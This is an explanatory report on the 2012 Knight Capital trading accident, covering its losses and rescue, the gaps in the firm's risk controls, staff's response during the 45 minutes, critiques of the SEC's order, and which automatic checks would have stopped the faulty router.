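Some accounts also give a figure of $764.3 million, which was Knight's loss for the whole third quarter. Wagner attributed that loss to the glitch. It included a $143 million charge for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position, which was an accounting estimate, not money lost on shares.

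The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, the figure with which Popper opened the New York Times report, or $170,000 a second, but it did not build up at a steady rate. Knight's position grew by about $2.5 million a second. The loss depended on how far prices had moved by the time Knight stopped, how far they then fell back, and what Goldman was willing to pay. Knight would have lost less from the same 45 minutes of trading if it had found a better way to exit the position.

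The later minutes also cost much more than the earlier ones, which the average doesn't show. In the model above, the loss grows with the square of the number of shares. If Knight had built up its positions at a steady rate, the first minute would have cost about $230,000 and the last about $20 million, and stopping halfway would have avoided three quarters of the loss. The real rate wasn't steady, and it must have risen when Knight accidentally activated Power Peg on the other seven servers.

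### The rescue and the merger

Knight's shares fell by 32 percent on the day of the accident and by another 63 percent the next day, to $2.58. Rexrode (2012) put the combined fall at 75 percent. With about 98 million shares outstanding, the company lost roughly $750 million in market value, well over the $440 million loss it had announced. Investors were evidently allowing for the possibility that Knight would fail.

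Knight was still solvent on paper. Its equity of $1.5 billion was more than three times the loss, but about $430 million of that equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, which a firm can't use to pay for shares, and the loss was larger than its cash at the end of June. A market maker also needs other firms to be willing to trade with it. At least two financial institutions had stopped trading with Knight by 2 August, according to Rexrode. In its reissued accounts, Knight Capital Group reported fewer orders from customers and a loss of confidence among its trading partners, and acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

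Over the weekend Knight agreed to a rescue, and on Monday, 6 August, six investors put in $400 million. The investment bank Jefferies led the group, which also included Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade, a retail broker that was one of Knight's customers. In return they received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, as A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* reported. Conversion would create about 267 million new shares, according to Knight Capital Group (2012), on top of the existing 98 million. The investors thus had a claim to about 73 percent of the company, at a price more than 40 percent below Thursday's close. GETCO also took over Knight's market-making role on the New York Stock Exchange until the deal was complete.

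In November, GETCO offered to buy the whole firm in cash and stock, valuing Knight at $3.50 a share. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer*, noted that this was 41 percent above the share price before the first reports of a possible deal. The offer was also more than twice the rescuers' conversion price, but only about a third of the share price the day before the accident. The two firms combined on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Thomas Joyce, who had run Knight since 2002, resigned as executive chairman two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

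## What Knight's other systems recorded and why none of it stopped the router

While Power Peg was trading, other parts of Knight had most of the information that SMARS lacked. But the controls that could block orders checked each one before the error occurred, and the records that showed the error had no way to trigger a block.

### Checks on the way in

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in three systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS: the interface its customers used, its order management system, and the system that filled customers' orders inside the firm. The SEC did not say what these controls tested. Such checks usually compare an order's size and price with a set maximum, which would catch an order typed with three extra zeros.

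There was nothing wrong with the 212 parent orders for such checks to catch. They were genuine orders from small investors, and their sizes were unchanged when they reached SMARS. The excess arose afterwards, when Power Peg kept sending child orders. Putting all the checks before the router makes sense if the router can only divide up the orders it receives, since correct parent orders would then produce correct child orders. Power Peg broke that assumption, and Knight had no adequate check after SMARS to compare the orders it sent with those it had received.

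### The price cap

One control did carry through to the child orders. Knight restricted the limit price of each parent order, which is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. A buy order's limit could be at most 9.5 percent above the best public offer when SMARS received the order, and a sell order's limit could be at most 9.5 percent below the best public bid. If the best offer was $10.00, no child buy order could be filled above $10.95.

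The cap limited the price of each share but not the number of shares, so Power Peg could have kept buying all morning as long as the stock stayed below $10.95. Most of the affected stocks probably did stay within such a range. After the accident, an Industry Working Group of exchanges and brokers proposed new safeguards in a letter to the SEC. According to Gulf News' *Kill switches proposed for trading exchanges*, the letter described Knight's volume of orders and trades as abnormally high but most of the price swings as small, and a control that tests only prices would miss that kind of error.

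The cap could still have helped in extreme cases such as Wizzard Software, which rose above $14. If the best offer was still near the previous close of $3.50 when SMARS received an order to buy Wizzard, the cap would have stopped Power Peg from paying more than about $3.83. At least 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than ten percent, so the cap might have prevented some of the worst trades in those stocks.

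The 9.5 percent limit did not apply to the 212 orders. Knight had received them before the market opened and meant to send them to the opening auction, in which an exchange matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price to start the day. Knight exempted all such orders. The SEC gave no reason for the exemption, but there may have been no reliable best bid or offer before the open from which to measure 9.5 percent.

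The SEC's description of the 212 orders as received before the open is hard to reconcile with its finding that "additional incoming parent orders" activated Power Peg after Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers during the crisis. Those later orders may have been waiting in Knight's systems since before the open, or the total of 212 may not include them. If they were new orders that arrived during normal trading, the cap should have applied to them.

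Allspaw comments in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that thresholds come from what the people who write them can imagine and what has already surprised them. A price cap protects against a familiar mistake, an order at a badly wrong price. Despite its gaps, the cap may also have looked adequate for years, because orders within it had nearly always been fine.

### Position limits that left out open orders

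Some of Knight's trading groups had limits on the positions they could hold. These limits did not count open orders.

Suppose a group has a $1 million limit and already holds $900,000 of stock. It sends ten orders at once, each to buy another $100,000. A test of only the current position passes all ten, because the group is still under its limit when it sends them. If they all trade, the group ends up with $1.9 million. The faster a system sends orders, the more it can have open before the first execution is reported back. A risk control that the NYSE introduced for its member firms in 2020 avoids this problem by counting unexecuted orders as well as executed ones.

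However, this gap was probably less important for Power Peg than it looks. Power Peg's child orders traded quickly and in small amounts, so even a limit that ignored open orders would soon have counted the growing position, if it covered the right account. Knight's limits covered only some trading groups. The SEC did not name the groups, but the unwanted shares were not part of any group's strategy, and Knight booked them elsewhere. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block orders.

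### The 33 Account

The unwanted shares went into an account Knight called the 33 Account. It temporarily held several types of positions, including those from executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled quantity of a parent order.

If a customer wanted to buy 500 shares, Knight's systems could match the first five executions of 100 shares to that order. Those five filled the order, so any later executions belonged to no order. Knight still owned the extra shares and had to record them, so it put them in the 33 Account.

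To sort executions this way, some program at Knight must have tracked how much of each parent order remained to be filled, which is the quantity R that Power Peg could no longer calculate. The SEC did not say whether the same part of the order-handling system sorted the executions and recognised the orders as complete, although it seems likely. Either way, Knight's software repeatedly and correctly determined that the customer needed no more shares, but used that result only to decide which account to put the extra shares in.

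Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million for the account, so holding $1.2 million of stock long and $800,000 short would reach it. A limit this low suggests that Knight expected the account to hold only leftovers. But Knight did not link the account to any automatic control on its overall exposure, so exceeding the limit did not affect the orders SMARS sent.

*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, says that the 33 Account went over its limit. The SEC's order does not say so outright, but there is no doubt that it did, because the final gross position of $6.65 billion was about 3,300 times the limit. The order doesn't establish that all of this was in the 33 Account, but the SEC's press release calls it "the account that received the executions", and the customers' own small orders can have accounted for very little of the total.

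We can also estimate when the account reached $2 million. The gross position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. The early pace was probably slower, because at first only one of the eight servers was running Power Peg, so the table includes slower starts.

| How fast the gross position grew | Time to reach $2 million |
|---|---|
| At the 45-minute average | 0.8 seconds |
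| At a tenth of the average | 8 seconds |
| Starting from zero and speeding up evenly to reach $6.65 billion after 45 minutes | 47 seconds |
| At a hundredth of the average | 81 seconds |

Even the slowest of these puts the account over its limit in under a minute and a half. Power Peg made 4 million executions, each adding about $1,660 to the gross position on average. At that rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit after about 1,200 executions.

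The 33 Account also combined positions that Knight's systems could not match to orders with positions they had put there for other reasons, so a large balance did not show where the shares had come from. The SEC found that staff could not quickly identify the nature or source of the positions building up that morning. A separate account for surplus executions from SMARS would have pointed to the router.

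### Why net exposure would have hidden the problem

Knight's limit for the 33 Account at least used a suitable measure, the gross position, because the net position at the end of the 45 minutes was about $350 million, only about 5 percent of the gross.

Figures Knight published before the accident show that a net position of that size would have looked ordinary. Its annual report for 2011 gave the average and highest month-end values of the securities it held, on both measures.

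| | Average month-end, 2011 | Highest month-end, 2011 | Unwanted positions, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | $4,057 million | $4,675 million | $6,650 million |
| Net | $356 million | $598 million | $350 million |

The net value of the unwanted positions was almost exactly equal to Knight's average net position in 2011. Adding them to Knight's positions at an average month-end would have given a net position of about $706 million, only 18 percent above the year's highest month-end figure. The gross position would have been about $10.7 billion, more than twice the highest month-end figure. These comparisons are rough because Knight's figures also include some options and bonds, and its positions may have been larger during the day than at month-end.

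Knight's published estimate of its market risk also depended on netting. In its report for 2011, Knight estimated that it would lose $33 million if prices fell ten percent. The same calculation for the positions of 1 August gives about $35 million, but Knight's actual loss on them was 13 times as large. The calculation is a reasonable way to estimate the loss if the whole market falls, but it leaves out the effect of Knight's own trades on prices.

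Netting is harmless within a single stock. A firm that buys 100 shares of Exelon and then sells 100 shares of Exelon no longer has a position, though it may have lost money on the trades. Netting becomes a problem when a firm subtracts a short position in one company from a long position in another, as if the two were bound to move together. The Industry Working Group proposed that exchanges limit each firm's "peak net notional exposure", which, despite its name, apparently adds long and short positions together instead of subtracting one from the other. The NYSE's later control is stricter because it counts every purchase and every sale as a positive amount, so both Exelon trades would use up part of the firm's daily limit.

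### PMON, the screen that showed the positions

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had happened. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. So PMON did show the error to people with authority, apparently early on.

PMON produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, so someone had to be looking at it. It displayed positions without their limits, so a viewer who saw $50 million in the 33 Account had to remember that the limit was $2 million to recognise that the position was 25 times that. PMON also had no connection to the sending of orders, so a breach had no effect on them until someone noticed it and acted.

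PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate. How far behind it fell that morning is not public. At the average pace, a figure one minute out of date would have been about $148 million too low. This would have made it hard to judge how large the problem was or how fast it was growing, but would not have hidden it for long, because even the outdated figure would soon have been many times the limit.

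Knight Capital Group had given investors a more reassuring description in its annual report for 2011, which stated that senior management and an independent risk control function monitored transactions, positions, and profits and losses "on a real-time basis". This doesn't necessarily contradict the SEC, since PMON may have kept up on ordinary days. But the company promised only that people would watch the figures. It repeated the statement word for word in its annual report for 2012, in a section that also disclosed the $461.1 million cost of the accident.

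The statement also suggests that someone at Knight could have checked a running profit-and-loss figure on 1 August. If so, price impact may have made that figure look less alarming than the position.

### Automatic shutdowns elsewhere in the firm

One trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit, so the firm knew how to make a system stop trading based on its own results. The SEC described these strategies in the present tense, in a footnote to its October 2013 order, which does not strictly prove that the shutdown existed on 1 August 2012. It probably did, because the footnote qualifies a sentence about that day's events.

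In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and one of its market-making desks mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday. The desk published prices based on that data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight altered the system so that it would stop quoting prices after receiving an execution. SMARS had no such direct link between its record of trades and whether it kept sending orders. Knight built the control for the system that had failed but, the SEC found, did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

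SMARS may have had no such limit partly because a router isn't supposed to have positions or profits of its own. A trading strategy trades to make money, so it is natural to measure its gains and losses and to stop it when the losses get too large. A router fills other people's orders. If it works, everything it buys or sells belongs to a parent order, so it has no position of its own to limit. This is an inference from how Knight arranged its controls, because the SEC did not ask why one group had a shutdown and the router had none.

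Knight's reviews of its controls did not close the gap. In the first, in 2011, compliance, business and technology staff mostly listed the existing controls, confirmed that each worked as intended, and concluded that they were sufficient. PMON could pass that test because it displayed positions, as it was meant to. The review did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop orders. Later reviews missed the same points. They also began from a written description of Knight's systems so incomplete that staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything.

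Allspaw argues that the way to prevent accidents is to learn where a firm's confidence in its systems came from, and complains that the SEC's order does not explain this. But the order's paragraphs about the 2011 review, which Allspaw's commentary skips because "it's just more about compliance", show at least one source of that confidence. Knight had checked its controls one by one and found that they worked, though the accident could happen without any of them being broken.

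### What the router lacked and the firm had

Knight's router kept no record of its positions, but other systems at the firm did.

As far as the SEC's account shows, SMARS never kept a record of what Knight held. Before it stopped working, Power Peg's count tracked the progress of one parent order at a time. The new code on the other seven servers processed orders correctly, so it evidently still tracked their progress properly, but this wasn't a record of Knight's positions either.

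The labels on the sell orders are further evidence. US rules require a broker to mark each sell order as "long" if the seller owns the shares, or "short" if not. On 1 August, Knight marked short sales as long. The SEC did not explain how this happened, but it would be expected if each child order copied its parent's label. If a customer wanted to sell 500 shares they owned, "long" was correct for the first 500 shares that Power Peg sold but wrong for the rest, which Knight was selling short. Marking those orders correctly would have required ownership information that the router either did not have or did not use.

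Knight as a firm did keep a record of its positions. Its software distinguished the customers' shares from the surplus, the 33 Account accumulated the surplus, and PMON displayed the account. The record was late, mixed with other positions, and shown without the account's limit, but it was good enough for senior staff to notice the problem at the open. That information could reach SMARS only through a person, who had to recognise what the figure meant, trace it to the router, and stop the router.

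## How people at Knight responded during the 45 minutes

People at Knight noticed the problem almost at once but could not find its source, and an attempted repair made it worse. The SEC's order outlines the response, and reporters who spoke to Knight employees and exchange officials that week added some of the timing. In the New York Times article *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) also compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days.

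| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | First "Power Peg disabled" e-mail; 97 by 9:30 | SEC finding |
| 9:30 | Market opens; senior staff see positions building up | SEC finding |
| First minute | Volume 12 percent above average | New York Times analysis |
| Third minute | Volume 116 percent above average | New York Times analysis |
| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight | Unnamed sources; the exchange confirmed contact "within minutes" |
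| Unknown | Knight removes the new code from seven servers | SEC finding, with no time given |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at six times the average | New York Times analysis |
| About 10:15 | The orders have stopped | SEC's figure of about 45 minutes; how they stopped is disputed |

### The e-mails before the open

Some of the orders for the Retail Liquidity Program, separate from the 212 that later caused the losses, carried instructions to trade before the official open. When SMARS processed them, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing a group of staff about once a minute. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The missed installation had caused these messages, which Knight received for an hour and a half before SMARS and its Power Peg function failed.

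Knight called these messages BNET rejects and had not designed them as alerts. The SEC found that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem, though searching the right inbox for "SMARS" might have saved a lot of time.

Even someone who read one of the e-mails might not have understood it. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so newer staff may never have heard of it, and "disabled" is the expected status of a retired function. The SEC did not explain why the function counted as disabled before 9:30 but ran afterward. One guess is that it could work only during regular trading hours.

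The number of such messages Knight received on a normal day also matters. Another 97 BNET rejects would have been easy to ignore if staff usually got hundreds each morning, but should have stood out if they usually got none. The SEC published the number only for 1 August. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the web-operations engineer John Allspaw asks whether Knight had ever sent these messages before and whether the recipients trusted them, but neither answer is public.

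### Seeing the problem and finding it

In the first minute of trading, the extra volume was small enough to pass for a busy opening. By the third minute, volume had more than doubled. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the open, and that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that exchange officials questioned the traders at Knight's booth on the trading floor, where many people already knew the trades were Knight's.

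A shutdown at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $6 million, assuming Knight built up its positions at a steady rate and the loss grew with the square of the shares traded, as in the simple model of price impact.

Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble working out where in the firm's systems the problem was, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot quoted. They could not tell from the 33 Account, because it held positions from several sources. Several market participants outside Knight guessed wrong too, telling Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak that somebody might have released in minutes a set of orders meant to last all day. Anyone looking for such a timing fault would have searched the programs that schedule trades, not the router.

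Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*. SMARS ran on eight servers, so somebody may have confused servers with sets of software. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the second-hand insider account, Knight first switched off new and experimental trading algorithms because people suspected the researchers who had written them. Engineers later used logs to trace the problem to SMARS. That order is plausible, since trading algorithms decide what to buy and a router only carries out the decision, but no better source confirms it.

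### The repair that spread the fault

In one of its attempts to fix the problem, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Engineers call this a rollback, which means undoing a change to return to the last version that worked. The trouble had started on the first morning of the new program, within days of the installation, so the new code was the obvious thing to suspect. The old version had run for years without flooding the market. Allspaw asks engineers whether it would surprise them that a team in this position tried a rollback, and most would presumably say no.

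The old version's good record, however, came from orders that did not have the reused flag set to "yes".

| Code on the server | Flag set to "no" | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary routing | Power Peg |
| New | Ordinary routing | Retail Liquidity Program |

The rollback returned seven servers to the old code, but Knight's other systems kept sending orders with the flag set to "yes". Those orders now started Power Peg on all eight servers. If Knight had been spreading them evenly, only one in eight had started it before the rollback.

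A full rollback would also have changed the flag on the orders, or stopped orders for the new program from reaching SMARS. To see that this was necessary, staff had to know that the flag once had a different meaning and that the old code still contained the function the flag used to start.

They could also have avoided the mistake by checking which server the excess orders came from. A count of child orders by server should have shown one machine sending far more than the other seven. Comparing the software on all eight would then have shown that this machine was the only one without the new code, so the new code was probably not to blame. Knight could then have disconnected that server. It is unknown whether anyone had such a count that morning or thought to ask for one.

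The time of the rollback is also unknown. Volume climbed until 9:58, which would fit a rollback before then, but other firms' reactions to the price swings could also have raised it. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the losses accelerated after the rollback, which fits the SEC's finding that the rollback worsened the problem. It also reports that the trouble spread to seemingly every stock, which is an exaggeration, since the SEC counted 154 stocks.

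### No rule for disconnecting a system

Knight had no supervisory procedures for handling a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. The SEC concluded that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

People outside Knight could not understand why it took so long to stop the trading. David Lauer, who had been a trader at a high-speed firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai of the Aite Group, a research firm, said that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch as a last resort. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017), an essay written as a classroom dialogue, includes a pupil who performs computer music and complains that Knight should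 have been able to stop the faulty server as easily as a player stops a dissonant chord. But Knight's staff, unlike a player who knows which chord is sounding, didn't know which server was at fault. To stop quickly, they would have had to shut off systems that might have been working properly.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS in response to the router's own abnormal behaviour, but it isn't established that Knight lacked the technical means to do so. It may instead have lacked a decision about who could shut the router off, and on what evidence.

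Shutting down would have meant turning away customers and losing revenue. Knight did tell its market-making clients that morning to send their orders for listed stocks elsewhere, according to its statement in Mondo Visione. One fund researcher told Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak that this was surely unprecedented in the industry. But market making had brought in about $2.8 million per trading day in 2011, so closing the whole business for a day would have cost as much revenue as Knight lost, on average, in 16 seconds of the accident. This comparison leaves out customers who might never have come back, and nobody at Knight could have known the rate of loss at the time. A rule written in advance would have let someone disconnect SMARS without weighing any of this.

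Rexrode reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012) that Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, had knee surgery the day before and returned to work that Wednesday to find the market in chaos. It is not publicly known when he arrived or whether anyone else could have ordered a shutdown without him.

### The error of October 2011

Knight had already lost money when its automated systems used bad information. In October 2011, its lead market making desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting from test data. That was about seven trading days' worth of pre-tax profit from market making, a serious loss even without hindsight.

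Knight made the system stop quoting after an execution, limited it to market hours, and added a check of the test data to a disaster recovery checklist. None of these changes could have helped on 1 August, because the orders came from a different system during market hours and involved no test data. Knight also still had no way to test whether its systems were using out-of-date data, so it had not fully fixed even the original problem.

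The SEC concluded that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly", with changes meant to prevent an exact repetition. The same desk had more erroneous trades in the following months, which gave Knight reason to look more widely, but Knight did not include the desk in its written description of its controls until July 2012.

Allspaw objects that anyone can pick out past events as warnings once they know the outcome. That is a fair point about small errors, which large firms make all the time, but it is weaker for an error that cost $7.5 million. In a wider review, the reviewers might not have discovered Power Peg, but they could have found that nothing would stop SMARS if it malfunctioned, without having to predict how it would go wrong.

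### Allspaw's criticism of the SEC's order

Allspaw mainly objects to how people read the order. Varma, for example, wrote that it "described exactly what happened". Allspaw thinks that for engineers to learn from an investigation, it must first explain the accident as the people closest to the work understood it, and only then recommend improvements. A regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules required. US aviation has a regulator and a separate body that investigates accidents, while electronic trading has only the SEC.

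Allspaw argues that counterfactuals, statements about what people could or should have done, cannot explain what happened that morning because they describe events that never took place. People generally do what makes sense to them, given their goals, what they are paying attention to and what they know. INSEAD Knowledge wrote in 2012 that "people failed to stop trades" after the exchange warned Knight. That is true, but it doesn't explain what those people thought was happening or what they were trying to do instead.

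Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Allspaw asks whether Knight's precautions would look as careless if it had lost only $1,000. The market access rule requires controls that are "appropriate" and "reasonably designed". He suspects that these words mean only that no accident has happened yet, in which case Knight's controls were appropriate on 31 July, the day before the loss.

Allspaw doesn't expect much from more procedures either. He cites Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert, who told an SEC meeting that NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's software and reviewers still found gaps that worried them. Diagnosing a fault under pressure takes practice and improvisation, which nobody can write down beforehand. The order also lists only what went wrong, so readers don't learn what Knight's staff did well.

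In a reply under the article, Richard Cook, a researcher whose work Allspaw cites, pointed out that hindsight biases people's judgements even after someone warns them about it. This means no one can conduct a perfectly objective investigation. Allspaw largely agreed.

A commenter called JC, who evidently knew trading systems, made the more damaging objection that the SEC had not invented its standard in hindsight, because in 2010 it had already required controls at the point where orders leave for the market. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, because ten trading firms would give ten different answers about which limits are appropriate.

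Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block an order, and the limit it had chosen for the 33 Account didn't block orders either. People might well disagree about how large a limit should be, but both gaps existed regardless of how the morning turned out. JC is right that Knight had broken a clear requirement, though as Allspaw points out, this doesn't explain why competent people thought their controls were good enough.

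### Which findings survive the criticism

The SEC's order mixes descriptions of Knight's systems and actions with opinions about them, and Allspaw's criticism applies mainly to the opinions.

| Factual finding | Related judgement |
|---|---|
| 97 e-mails named SMARS and Power Peg before the open | They were a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault |
| One of the eight servers lacked the new code | A simple double-check could have averted the accident |
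| SMARS received no message that the parent orders were full | Knight lacked adequate controls in SMARS |
| Removing the new code started Power Peg on the other servers | Technology staff "needed clear guidance" on disconnecting |
| Knight made three changes after the 2011 error | Its response was too narrow |

The findings in the left-hand column would still hold if Knight had lost $1,000, while those in the right-hand column depend partly on what it is reasonable to expect of people.

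Some counterfactuals are sounder than Allspaw allows. A working count would have ended the Power Peg loop whatever anyone at Knight was thinking, because of how the code worked. Whether a second technician would have caught the missed server depends on whether that person compared the files on all eight machines or trusted the same report of a successful installation as the first technician.

The paragraphs on capital thresholds, which Allspaw also dismisses as having little value for explanation or prevention, describe the defects of the 33 Account and PMON. Those defects partly explain why people who could see the problem did not understand it sooner, which is the question Allspaw wants answered.

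### How the orders stopped

The sources disagree on who stopped the orders. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, as quoted by Slashdot, said the exchange called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". *The Knight Capital Disaster* says Knight itself used a kill switch at 10:15 and ended its trading for the day. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that Knight "was forced to shut down its systems for part of that day", without saying who or what forced it. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending the orders.

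More than one of these could be true. SMARS was sending orders to several trading venues, according to the SEC, so the New York Stock Exchange could have cut off its own connection while Knight still had to stop the rest. The orders also seem to have stopped gradually. Volume fell sharply after 9:58 and was close to normal by 10:15, which would be odd if Power Peg had run at full speed until a single shutdown at 10:15.

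In a filing of 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight blamed the installation of trading software and added that "this software was subsequently removed from our systems". It is unclear whether Knight meant the new code, whose removal had made the accident worse, or Power Peg, whose removal may have fixed the problem.

It is also unknown how much of the loss came after the rollback, what the exchange told Knight in its calls, or whether anyone proposed disconnecting SMARS and met resistance. Knight began an internal review that August but did not publish a full account of the morning. Its settlement with the SEC required an outside consultant to review Knight's controls and report to the firm and the SEC's staff. Shareholders also sued, and the people involved might have testified at a trial. But the parties agreed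 to settle for $13 million before the court ruled on Knight's motion to dismiss, according to *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers, Saxena White.

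## Which automatic checks would have stopped the orders

An automatic check could have stopped Power Peg without anyone at Knight working out what was wrong. The simplest check would have compared the number of shares sent out for each customer's order with the size of that order, and would have acted within the first second or so. Limits on the rate of orders, the firm's position or its losses would mostly have acted later, but they can catch errors that this comparison would miss.

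### Counting the shares sent for each order

Let Q be the size of the parent order, E the shares executed so far, O the shares in child orders that are still open, and c the size of the next child order. The router may send that child order only if

E + O + c ≤ Q

Take the customer who wants to buy 500 shares, and a router that sends child orders for 100 shares each.

| Event | Executed (E) | Open (O) | E + O | Room for another 100? |
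|---|---|---|---|---|
| The router sends five child orders | 0 | 500 | 500 | No |
| Three of them trade | 300 | 200 | 500 | No |
| One lapses without trading | 300 | 100 | 400 | Yes |
| The router sends a replacement | 300 | 200 | 500 | No |
| Both open orders trade | 500 | 0 | 500 | No |

A trade moves shares from O to E, so their sum doesn't change. The sum rises only when the router sends an order, and falls only when an order ends without trading in full. The check therefore works even if reports of trades arrive late. If reports of lapsed orders arrive late, the router waits longer than necessary but doesn't buy too much.

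The rule uses only numbers of shares, so a program could apply it without data on the stock's price, the state of the market or how much money Knight had. On 1 August it would have stopped each Power Peg loop when it reached the size of the customer's order, which takes less than a second for 500 shares. It would also have made the rollback almost harmless, because the same limit would have applied to Power Peg on the other seven servers. Knight would have filled 212 small orders by an outdated method. The SEC cited a control of this kind, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, as an example of what Knight lacked.

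The check works only if each child order carries the right reference to its parent, and it cannot catch errors in the parent order itself. It also cannot apply to orders without a parent, such as the quotes that Knight's market-making desk published from test data in October 2011. Some deliberate tactics, such as sending the full quantity to several exchanges at once, would need a limit above Q.

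### Limits on rate, position and loss

A rate cap limits how many orders a system can send in a set period. It needs only a counter and a clock, but the right limit is hard to choose. A cap on the whole router must be high enough to allow for a busy opening. The SEC did not publish how many orders SMARS normally sent, so nobody outside Knight can tell when such a cap would have taken effect. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was only 12 percent above average in the first minute.

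A cap on the number of child orders per parent order would have been more sensitive. The parent orders that Beason and Wahal studied produced about 130 child orders each. Suppose a firm allows 1,000 per parent order in a day. If each child order produced one execution, the average Power Peg loop would have reached the cap in under two and a half minutes, after trading about 100,000 shares. The 212 loops together would have traded about 21 million shares, or 5 percent of the actual total. A program that makes the same error slowly could stay under the cap for much longer. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices a lot, but not one that slowly added to its positions.

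A cap on gross position limits the value of what the firm holds, long and short, plus the value of its open orders. With G for the gross position, V for the open orders, v for the next order and L for the limit, the firm may send the order only if

G + V + v ≤ L

A dollar cap on positions needs prices as well as share counts, and up-to-date records from every system it covers. Its effect also depends heavily on whether it covers one account or the whole firm. Enforcing Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have blocked the orders within a minute and a half, even at the slowest growth rate considered earlier. But Knight would have had to decide which systems a breach should stop, since the account held positions from several sources.

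A cap on the whole firm would have needed to be far higher, because Knight's gross position averaged $4.06 billion at month-ends in 2011. If Knight had started the day with a position of that size and a $5 billion cap, Power Peg could have added about $940 million before reaching the cap. That would have taken six minutes at a constant pace, or 17 minutes if the pace had risen evenly from zero.

A loss limit can catch trading that loses money without leaving a position, which even a tight position cap would miss. Nanex's figures imply that Knight was losing $600 a second on Exelon. At that rate, a $100,000 loss limit would have triggered in less than three minutes.

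A loss limit may trigger very late against a program that only buys. Suppose Power Peg keeps buying for the 500-share order at an ask of $10.02 while the bid stays at $10.00. If the firm values its shares at the bid, each execution of 100 shares adds $2 to the loss. At the average pace of seven executions a second, the loss takes two hours to reach $100,000, and by then the firm owns about 5 million shares worth $50 million. If the buying pushes up the price, the limit may trigger even later, because paper profits can hide the loss, as in the earlier model of price impact.

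With a manual kill switch, an authorised person, rather than a formula, decides when the system cancels its open orders and stops sending new ones. The switch can stop kinds of errors that nobody foresaw, if somebody recognises them. On 1 August, however, senior staff saw the positions at the market open but did not know which system to stop.

The table compares the five checks. The losses come from the same simple model, scaled to Knight's $460 million, so they are rough.

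| Check | Information it needs | When it would have acted | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order quantity | Share counts only | At the first surplus child order | Almost none |
| Rate cap of 1,000 child orders per parent | Order counts and a clock | After about 2½ minutes | About $1 million |
| Gross position cap of $2 million on the 33 Account | Positions, open orders and prices | Within 1½ minutes | Almost none |
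| Gross position cap of $5 billion on the firm | Positions, open orders and prices | After 6 to 17 minutes | About $9 million |
| Loss limit | Positions, purchase costs and current prices | Unknown, and perhaps only after prices fell back | Possibly far more than the limit |
| Manual kill switch | Whatever a person can work out | At 9:35, if staff had acted on the exchange's call | About $6 million |

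The order-quantity check is clearly the best one for this fault, but a firm would still need a position cap and a loss limit to catch the errors that check misses.

### The cost of a false alarm

The SEC held a roundtable on trading technology on 2 October 2012, two months after Knight's loss. Executives at the roundtable generally supported kill switches but worried about triggering them by mistake, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012). The quoted phrase in the title came from Anna Ewing of Nasdaq. Lou Steinberg, the chief technology officer of TD Ameritrade, wanted a "human discussion" in some cases of unusual trading, because an automatic switch that cut off his firm could itself destabilise the market.

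Schapiro, the SEC's chair, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA, the panellists preferred several layers and thresholds, and wanted time to explain themselves before a switch acted. In the model, ten minutes of discussion starting at 9:35 on 1 August would have raised Knight's loss from about $6 million to about $51 million.

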